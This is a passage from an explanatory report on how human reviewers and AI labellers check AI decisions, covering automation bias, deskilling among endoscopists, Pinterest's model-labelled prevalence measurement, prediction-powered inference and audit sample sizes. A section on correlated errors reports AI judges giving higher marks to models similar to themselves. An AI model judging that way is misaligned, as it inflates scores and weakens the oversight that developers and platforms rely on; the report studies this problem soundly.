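The reviewers mostly checked the software's suggestions, so their labels would reveal many of its wrong answers but hide some of its omissions. Even so, clinicians found slightly more mentions overall with suggestions than without. A hospital that wants complete records may therefore do well to show suggestions, but it should not show them when measuring the software.

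Suggestions from a model can also improve labels without much sign that workers are copying them. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, had 54 online workers sort customers' questions into 21 categories. Workers who saw the model's five likeliest categories were 6% more accurate than those without help. It made no significant difference whether the model's first choice was right 44% or 59% of the time, which suggests the workers used their own judgement. But each question had one right answer, and a list of five still left workers a choice.

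Newer work on subjective questions is less reassuring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggestions from language models on 410 annotators. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and changed which labels they chose. The models then scored better against these labels than against labels from people who had worked alone. In content moderation, no later event can correct a judgement label, so that apparent improvement could go unchallenged.

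The usual remedy is blind review, in which people label a case before they see the AI's answer. Suppose an AI is wrong about 50 of 1,000 posts and a blind reviewer is wrong about 100, with independent errors. They will disagree about 140 posts, 45 because the AI is wrong and 95 because the reviewer is. A more senior reviewer has to settle all 140, and nobody will notice the 5 posts that both got wrong. A reviewer who sees the AI's answers and corrects half of its mistakes might raise only 25 objections. That takes much less work to settle, but it makes the AI's error rate look like 2.5% instead of 5%.

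Hiding some of the suggestions may add less work than settling the disagreements. In Levy and colleagues' study, a correct suggestion cut the median time to choose a label from 7 seconds to 5. At those speeds, hiding the suggestion in one case out of ten would add 4% to the total time. In medicine, doctors can record their own reading before they see the AI's answer, then use both to decide on treatment, so the patient still benefits from both.

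### Loss of skill

Blind review works only if reviewers can still do the job unaided. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

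Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

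| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If exposure to AI caused the fall, it also distorts comparisons between AI and people. A trial that began after the AI arrived would show an improvement of 2.9 points from using it, even though the doctors had found adenomas more often before it arrived than they did with its help. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this distortion explains part of the benefit reported in earlier randomised trials.

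There are other possible explanations for the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas, which would help explain why the rate was lower than before even with the AI on.

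The result held up when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change. Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are also unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas within about three months. They may instead have looked less carefully because they had become used to the AI's help.

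A later trial in Norway supports that interpretation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. None of the differences was statistically significant.

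The doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, whereas those in Norway had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. But their trial doesn't rule out a lasting effect, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved further. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a harmful effect of AI.

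The evidence doesn't establish whether skills decline, or how quickly, but it justifies regular checks. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend separately auditing doctors' performance with and without AI, and scheduling periods of practice without it. They argue that doctors may reasonably shift their attention to other parts of the examination when AI takes over detection. A hospital can accept that shift in everyday care, but to check the AI it still needs some doctors who can work unaided.

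### Vigilance when errors are rare

A skilled reviewer who works blind may still miss a problem that almost never occurs. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Experts also miss more positive cases when those cases are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. A test with many positive cases can therefore understate reviewers' error rates at work.

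People seem to adjust to rare targets by requiring stronger evidence before they report one. This is sensible if a false alarm is as bad as a miss, but not if the target is a bomb or a cancer. In further experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to correct the habit failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. The benefit lasted when targets became rare again.

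Airports use a similar method called threat image projection. Software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and afterwards tells the screener that the threat was artificial. This gives screeners more threats to find and shows their employer how many they miss. Levy and colleagues propose doing the same for annotators by planting wrong suggestions and alerting anyone who accepts one.

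Planted errors also help an employer estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose a reviewer checks 8,000 AI decisions in a month, and the AI is wrong about 40 of them. The employer plants 80 more errors. The reviewer catches 56 of the planted errors, or 70%, and reports 28 real ones. Dividing 28 by 0.7 gives an estimate of 40 real errors, which matches the actual number. Without the planted errors, the employer would have counted only 28.

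This calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If the reviewer catches only 35% of real errors, 28 reports mean the AI made about 80 mistakes. An employer can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so a high score doesn't show that reviewers would notice a new kind. Planted cases also take up time, and in a live system the employer must remove them before anyone acts on them.

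### A shrinking supply of newcomers

AI tends to take over routine cases first, which are also the cases beginners learn on. Suppose a platform has 100 expert reviewers, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and nobody replaces them. After five years it will have 59. Its audits may work well throughout that time, and the platform may not realise how scarce experts have become until it needs more of them. If experts take years to train, hiring beginners then won't solve the problem quickly.

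Early evidence on learning with AI is fairly encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six endoscopists, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised the share of examinations in which inexperienced doctors found a polyp from 31.9% to 39.5%. The share was 36.3% after the AI was removed, but Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting effect after adjusting for differences between patients.

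The trainees in both studies still examined patients themselves. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that trainees may learn to look for the AI's marks rather than for polyps, and recommend regular sessions without the AI. If AI handles routine cases alone, beginners may not get even this assisted practice.

Old cases can replace some of the practice that trainees lose to automation. A trainee radiologist can read archived mammograms and check their answers against cancer registry records. Archives are less useful for training moderators, because someone has to relabel the cases whenever the rules change.

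### A comparison group that doesn't want to exist

People may also choose to stop working without AI. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this when they measured AI's effect on software developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers list 246 tasks on projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

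That result applies to tools that are now far out of date. But it shows why the tasks without AI were needed, because the developers misjudged the direction of the effect.

The researchers began a larger trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains why its results are unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, and another never finished any task for which AI was forbidden. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people.

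Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR's researchers think the true gains were probably larger, because the trial tended to lose the people and tasks that benefited most from AI.

This bias can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and 80% on the other four, an average saving of 38%. If the developer withholds those four, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%. Reweighting can't correct this, just as it can't correct for applicants whom a lender always refuses.

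Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from a 30% increase a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong developers had been in the first trial.

Another solution is to compare people who all use AI. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This design doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it can't show how either group compares with unaided people.

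METR knew which tasks allowed AI, but a company that buys labels from online workers may not know whether they used it. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 online workers to summarise research abstracts and looked for signs of machine writing in their text and keystrokes. They estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a later experiment that year, Veselovsky and other colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used one when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

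Choosing a label takes less work than writing a summary, so fewer people may bother to use AI for it. But models are much better and more widely used now than in 2023, and a single click leaves an investigator little evidence of whether someone used AI.

Even a minority of annotators who copy a model's answers can distort an evaluation of that model. Suppose the model gives the right answer to 80% of yes-or-no questions, and honest annotators are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The model will match the annotators' labels on 74% of questions. If a third of the annotators secretly copy its answers, it will match 83%. A gold set won't necessarily expose them, because anyone who copies a good model will get most of the test questions right. To catch them, the buyer would need to use questions that the model is known to get wrong, or to watch people work.

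## Can other AI models supply the labels?

A company that suspects its annotators of copying a model's answers could save money by getting the labels directly from the model. Pinterest uses model-generated labels to estimate prevalence every day and has published an unusually detailed account of its method.

### A daily measurement at Pinterest

As *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* explains, Pinterest starts with a random sample of the posts people saw that day. A post's chance of selection is proportional to

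views × (risk score^*γ* + *ε*).

The risk score comes from the models that enforce Pinterest's rules, *γ* sets how strongly the sample favours risky posts, and *ε* is a small number that gives every post some chance of being selected. Pinterest then corrects for the unequal chances with inverse probability weighting, as in the example of the lender's lottery. In three policy areas, using the risk score gave samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations. But favouring risky posts too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising *γ* from 1 to 4 made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few posts with tiny chances of selection dominated the result.

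The risk score affects only which posts Pinterest samples, so mistakes in the enforcement models don't bias the estimate. If those models wrongly give low scores to posts that use a new slang term, some of those posts will still enter the sample and carry more weight. In a simulation, making the scores much less informative left the estimate within 0.3% of the truth but widened its confidence interval by 63%.

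A language model then labels each sampled post and gives a short reason. It receives the image or video frames, the accompanying text and an expert-reviewed description of the policy. Before Pinterest uses the model for a policy, the model must do well enough on an expert gold set, and the prevalence it measures must be close to the result of majority votes by three human reviewers. After that, people label a random part of the daily sample, and experts keep the gold set up to date. If measured prevalence jumps, Pinterest repeats the labelling and sends the posts that contributed most to its experts before accepting the change as real.

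Pinterest reports that this is about 15 times faster than human review and over 10 times cheaper. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three reviewers per post and reports that it is over 30 times cheaper and 10 times faster. The two cost figures are consistent if three reviews cost three times as much as one. Pinterest used to measure prevalence monthly or quarterly. It can now typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% of the usual level.

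The model is also easier to update than a workforce. After a policy change, experts relabel the gold set under the new rule, which shows what kinds of post have changed category. Engineers then revise the model's instructions and test them against the new labels. New instructions take effect in seconds, whereas retraining reviewers around the world is slow and expensive. AI labeling may handle concept drift better than the old workforce did, as long as experts can interpret the new rule.

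The labels themselves are good but not expert. On a gold set of adult content, Tian and colleagues found that language models were about as good as one non-expert reviewer and worse than specialists. Even that comparison flatters some of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score only half a point below the reviewer's, but in one configuration its false positive rate was 47.7 percentage points higher. It made up for this by catching more violations, which works on a gold set where about half the posts are violations. It wouldn't work on a sample of mostly harmless posts. (The gold set also includes many hard cases, so false positives should be much rarer on ordinary posts.)

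Pinterest later tested newer models, with instructions written to avoid false positives. The table compares them, in percentage points, with one non-expert reviewer in one policy area.

| Labeller | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 |
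| Majority of three model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 |

Voting helped the models, but they still missed more violations than one reviewer did. Recall also differed by 18 points between Gemini and Claude, which is a reason to test again before replacing one model with another.

Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) have more confidence in AI labels. In *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, they tested GPT on more than 1,000 tasks that people had already labelled and found it "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators". They estimate that rating 240 State of the Union speeches on ten qualities costs $3.46 with GPT-5 and about $2,600 with people. OpenAI's support for the research is one reason for caution. A bigger one is that the ground truth for subjective qualities, such as how pessimistic a speech sounds, was ordinary human coding, so the tests can't show whether GPT shares the coders'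 mistakes.

### When violations are rare

At a prevalence of 0.1%, 1,000 of every million views go to violating posts. A labeller with 90% recall finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000 views, it adds 999 false violations. Measured prevalence is then 0.19%, almost twice the true figure, and just over half of the measured violations are false. The missed violations distort the estimate much less, since without the false positives measured prevalence would be 0.09%.

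Such a low false positive rate is hard to verify. With simple random sampling, narrowing it to between 0.09% and 0.11% takes about 380,000 human labels, as many as measuring a prevalence of 0.1% by hand with the same precision.

People can get most of the benefit by reviewing only what the model flagged. In the example, they would review 1,899 views, including all the false positives. They wouldn't catch the 100 violations the model missed, so the estimate would be 10% too low instead of 90% too high. Pinterest does some of this when it sends influential posts to experts. It also applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of measured prevalence. Its experts usually find that the false positives are borderline posts, so the company can learn something about what users see even from an inflated figure.

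A constant error would leave the trend intact, but a model update can change the error. If an update halved the false positive rate in the example, measured prevalence would fall from 0.19% to 0.14%, and the platform would seem about a quarter safer. Pinterest keeps the same model version where it can and tests every update against the gold set.

Errors in AI labels can also carry over into other measurements. Pinterest runs hundreds of experiments at once, too many to label separately. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that sorts posts into bands by an ordinary classifier's score. Engineers use a language model's daily labels to estimate what share of each band belongs to a category, such as AI-generated images. They can then estimate the category's prevalence for any group of users from how that group's views are spread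 across the bands. In about 300 audits, the method's 95% confidence interval included the language model's own estimate 92% of the time.

The audits compare the method's estimates with those from the language model, whose labels Xu and colleagues treat as ground truth. As they acknowledge, both estimates share any error in those labels, so the comparison can't reveal it. If the language model mislabeled photographs in a certain style as AI-generated, the two estimates could match exactly and still be wrong.

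### Correcting the AI with a few human labels

Many developers use AI labels because they can't keep their experts. *EuroExec* (2026), which had people grade models' answers about business decisions, notes that adding newer models to the comparison becomes harder as the organisation loses access to the original graders. In a test suite described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people scored 15 of 54 items and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, which the paper calls a real weakness. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat an AI judge's output as ground truth or correct it using rules of thumb.

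*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) offers a better correction. Suppose an AI marks 8% of 100,000 posts as violations. People label a random 1,000 of the posts and mark 6.5% as violations, while the AI marked 8% of the same 1,000. The AI's rate is 1.5 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 is 8 − 1.5 = 6.5%.

The human labels alone would also have given 6.5%, but only because the sample happened to contain a typical share of posts that the AI had marked. In an unlucky sample, the AI might have marked 9% and people 7.5%. The human labels alone would then give 7.5%, while the corrected estimate would still be 6.5%, because the AI's labels on the other posts show that the sample was unusual.

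The benefit is a smaller standard error. With *n* human labels and *N* AI labels, the standard error is

√(variance of the AI–human difference / *n* + variance of the AI's labels / *N*).

If the AI and people disagree on about 5% of posts, the standard error is √(0.0498/1,000 + 0.0736/100,000), or 0.71 percentage points, compared with 0.78 points for the human labels alone. The 100,000 AI labels therefore reduce the error only modestly, and another million would hardly help, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 1,000 posts that people labelled. An AI that disagreed with people on only 2% of posts would lower the standard error to 0.45 points.

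The original method can do worse than human labels alone if the AI is inaccurate. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by giving the AI's labels a weight between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which gives the original method. The best weight is estimated from the data. In the example it is about 0.57, which reduces the standard error to 0.61 points and matches the precision of about 1,650 human labels alone. With a reasonably large sample, the weighted method is essentially never worse than human labels alone.

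Neither version assumes anything about how the AI makes mistakes, which is a great advantage over methods that try to detect drift without labels. Both require the human labels to be correct and the labelled posts to be a random sample of the cases in question. Successful appeals are not a random sample, because users choose which decisions to appeal. A sample from last year is also unsuitable if the rules or the posts have changed since.

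### At most twice the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no method can replace nearly all human labels with AI labels when the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Even with unlimited AI labels, a developer who wants an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy needs at least half as many human labels as without them.

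AI labels can make each human label worth at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²) labels, where *ρ* is the correlation between the AI judge's marks and the correct marks. Dorner and colleagues show that *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge's marks are right no more often than the model's answers.

Suppose a new model and its judge each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. The judge marks the model's answer wrong whenever its own answer differs. How useful these marks are depends on how many questions both get wrong.

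| Questions both get wrong | Answers marked wrong | Of those, truly wrong | Measured accuracy | Most that 1,000 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 80% | 1,800 |
| 10, as expected by chance | 180 | 90 | 82% | 1,640 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 90% | 1,250 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1,000 |

The model's true accuracy is 90% throughout. With 50 shared errors, the judge's estimate is also 90%, but only because it rejects 50 correct answers and accepts 50 wrong ones. Without human labels, the developer can't know that these errors cancel out.

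An uncorrected judge can even rank models in reverse. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, and two newer models are right on those 80 as well. On the other 20, one model gets 5 right and the other gets 10, and both otherwise give the same wrong answers as the judge. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong, so it gives the model with 85 correct answers a score of 95 and the model with 90 correct answers a score of 90.

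In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the theoretical saving was nearly always below a factor of two and often much smaller. The exceptions came when leading models judged a much weaker one. The tests used models from 2024, but the theorem doesn't depend on when the models were made.

The limit of two depends on judging being about as hard as answering. A program can be hard to write but easy to test, so a judge that runs tests may be far more reliable than the model that wrote the program. If a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises from two to eight. A platform may be in a similar position if a small, fast model enforces its rules and a large, slow one labels a sample. The platform loses that advantage if it also uses its best model for enforcement.

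The theorem also assumes simple random sampling. A developer could instead divide the questions into groups and sample some groups more heavily, but Dorner and colleagues found that even then, AI labels rarely did better than doubling the value of the human ones. The limit applies to estimates of an average, so a company that wants to find individual mistakes can still save a lot of work by having people check only the cases where two models disagree, though they will miss any mistakes that the models share.

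The same limit applies to cheap human labels. If crowd workers are less accurate than the model they grade, their labels can at most halve the number of expert labels required. A platform whose AI outperforms its ordinary reviewers would therefore gain less than it might expect by rehiring them to check the AI's work.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models share more errors than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For a second set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%.

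Some of this agreement may be harmless, because some wrong answers are tempting and the answer key is sometimes wrong. People might make many of the same errors, but the study didn't compare the models with people. The pattern across models is harder to dismiss, because errors were shared more often not only by models from the same company, as expected, but also by pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the ground truth, the scores were too high for models less accurate than that one, especially those from the same company, and too low for more accurate ones.

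Models' preference for résumés they had written is known as self-preference, and it affects AI judges too. Using another company's model as the judge isn't enough to prevent it, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The researchers measured how alike two models are by how much more often they agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

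Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. These results are correlations on multiple-choice tests, and the models are now old. Still, the shared errors of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

A developer can try to correct for a judge model's preference, but may not be able to tell whether that preference is a bias. Many judges prefer longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for this on a dataset in which GPT-4 had supplied the ground truth by ranking seven answers to each prompt. With the correction, the method found 52% of the top two answers, down from 58%. The correction looked like a mistake because GPT-4 also ranks detailed answers higher. It helped on a dataset whose human labelers didn't favor length. In a third dataset,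 people gave longer summaries higher scores, so length may have been a real merit.

Shared errors also make other employers' decisions less useful for checking whether an applicant was wrongly rejected. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen its interviewees at random. The 20% isn't an error rate, because good recruiters would also agree about many unsuitable applicants. But 20 rejections by similar models are much weaker evidence that someone is unsuitable than 20 independent rejections would be.

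### Training the next model on AI labels

AI labels can work well for training. Goel and colleagues had small models label examples from 15 language tasks, then trained larger models on those labels. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, even though the small models were right only 79.2% of the time. Training on correct labels raised accuracy to 86.3%, so the AI labels gave about two-thirds of that improvement. The gains were larger when the small and large models made different mistakes.

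A student can outperform its teacher because it starts with knowledge the teacher lacks, and because scattered labelling errors give it no consistent pattern to learn. But it can learn consistent errors, so if the teacher always labels a certain insult as harmless, the student will probably do so too. The problem extends beyond moderation because, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes, AI judges' verdicts now help train other language models and filter their data.

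The risk grows when each generation of models learns only from the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare cases vanish first, and later models produce a narrower and less accurate picture of the original data. Chance alone can eliminate rare cases. Suppose 1% of a model's output concerns a rare disease, and the next model trains on 100 examples of that output. There is a 37% chance that none of the examples mentions the disease, in which case neither the next model nor its successors can learn about it.

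Keeping the original data can limit or prevent model collapse. In the same paper, keeping a tenth of it in every round made the decline much milder. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the severe results come from discarding old data at each step. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, performance did not collapse. Few developers would discard all their human data, so such a severe decline is unlikely.

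A platform that labels real posts with AI is safer still in one respect, because users keep supplying new posts and only the labels are artificial. But the advice to keep real data depends on the old labels staying correct, and some won't after a rule change. The platform will then need new labels from people who understand the new rule.

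## How much human checking is enough, and who pays for it?

The number of human labels that a company or hospital needs depends mainly on what it wants to find out about its AI, and much less on how many decisions the AI makes. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases checked approximates this limit, and gives 0.6% for the 500 reviews in Utah's prescribing pilot.

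This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If inserted test cases show that they catch only 70%, the limit rises to 0.14%, and the company would need about 4,300 clean cases to get it back to 0.1%.

### Detecting a rise in errors

Suppose an AI is known to have an error rate of 1%, and the company wants to find out if the rate rises to 2%. It chooses a test that detects such a rise 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The number of cases it has to check is

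*n* = (1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98))² / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 980.

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

| Change to detect | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| From a known 1% to 2% | 980 |
| From 1% to 2%, if a sample has to establish the old rate too | 2,320 before and 2,320 after |
| From a known 0.1% to 0.2% | 9,900 |
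| From a known 1% to 1.2% | 20,500 |

Each figure covers a single population. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% separately in each of the EU's 24 official languages, a platform has to check 24 × 980 = 23,520 posts. If it also wants separate results for five types of violation, it has to check 117,600 posts, which takes 1,960 hours at a minute per post. Doing this every month would take about 13 full-time reviewers.

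Checking one overall sample is cheaper but can miss a serious local failure. Suppose 1% of posts are in a particular language, and the AI's error rate in that language jumps from 1% to 20%. The overall error rate rises only to 1.19%, an increase that takes more than 20,000 random checks to detect reliably. Thirty checks in that language would reveal the problem about 95% of the time.

Sampling each group separately doesn't help when nobody knows where a rare harm will occur. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 cases, a sample of 980 has a 9% chance of containing one. Reviewers would need about 30,000 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Complaints and deliberate searches find examples more cheaply.

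A fixed percentage is a poor rule because it leads to too few checks in small services and more than necessary in large ones.

| Decisions a month | Checks at 1% | Highest plausible error rate if all checks are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 300,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 0.003% |

A hospital with 5,000 decisions a month would have to check about 2,250 of them to establish an error rate below 0.1%. If 200 hospitals use the same AI, its developer could instead ask each of them to check 15 decisions and combine the results. The combined sample would reveal a fault in the AI that affects all the hospitals, but probably not one that affects only a single hospital.

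### Letting some fraud through

When a company blocks a card payment, reviewers can't supply the missing label, which is whether the cardholder would later have disputed the payment as fraudulent. A blocked payment leaves nothing to dispute. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how the payments company Stripe deals with this, using the example of a model that blocks payments with a fraud score above 50. A year later, engineers train a new model in the same way, and it performs much worse. Manapat attributes this to the old model having blocked much of the fraud that the new one needed to learn from, though fraudsters do also change their tactics.

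The remedy is a hold-out group. Stripe lets through a small random share of the payments it would normally block and waits to see which ones cardholders dispute. In Manapat's illustration, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50, so Stripe would normally block them. It lets 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 are fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50, so the model identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. When engineers retrain the model, they count each of the 5,000 payments 20 times because it represents 20 payments that scored above 50.

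Those 4,000 frauds are a lot to accept, but fraud is much rarer in practice. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. A million payments would then include about 1,000 frauds, and the system would block about 1,000 honest payments. If it also blocked 800 of the frauds, a 5% hold-out group would let through about 40 of those frauds and 50 of the blocked honest payments. The company would miss 240 frauds instead of 200, but it would learn that recall was probably between 74% and 84%.

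Companies can reduce the cost further, as in a lender's lottery, by choosing mostly borderline cases, which here are payments with scores just above 50. Manapat suggests treating this as a budget for deliberate fraud losses, such as $10,000 a month. The shop normally bears the loss from a disputed payment, so a processor that runs such experiments ought to reimburse the shop.

### Withholding a medical risk score

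Compensation works less well when the harm is an illness. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Doctors can use a score called ASPRE to find women at high risk and give them aspirin, which makes the condition less likely. A new score trained on the resulting records would underestimate these women's risk, a problem that Scotland's SPARRA tool also faces.

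Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose that doctors treat a random group of women according to ordinary best practice, without calculating their scores. Data from this group would then be used to train the next version of the score. Records of women who had a score but no aspirin are not a substitute, because the score rated most of those women as low-risk.

A larger hold-out group produces a better score, but more women have to go without one. With *N* women in total and *n* in the hold-out group, the expected number of cases of pre-eclampsia is

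*k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*),

where *k*₁ is the average risk without a score and *k*₂(*n*) is the average risk with a score trained on *n* women. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, and using simulated data, they estimated that the best size was 10,271 (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method gave 13,313 and almost the same number of cases. When in doubt, they recommend a group that is slightly too large, because the number of cases can rise faster when the group is too small.

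The best size for the hold-out group grows more slowly than the population. Suppose the population is *N* and the hold-out group is *n*. If prediction errors cause a harm of *b*/*n* to each woman who gets a score, and each woman in the hold-out group bears an extra harm of *a*, the total harm is roughly *an* + *bN*/*n*. This is smallest when *n* = √(*bN*/*a*), so a population 100 times as large needs a hold-out group only 10 times as large. If the estimate of 10,271 scaled this way, the best share would fall from 2.6% for 400,000 pregnancies to 0.26% for 40 million.

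Their figures imply that going without the score would lead to about 17 to 32 more cases among the 10,271 women in the hold-out group, depending on which of two estimates of *k*₁ is used. Among the other 390,000 women, the score would prevent roughly 630 to 1,230 cases compared with no score. Without a hold-out group, though, these women would realistically have an outdated score, so the true benefit of the hold-out group would be smaller.

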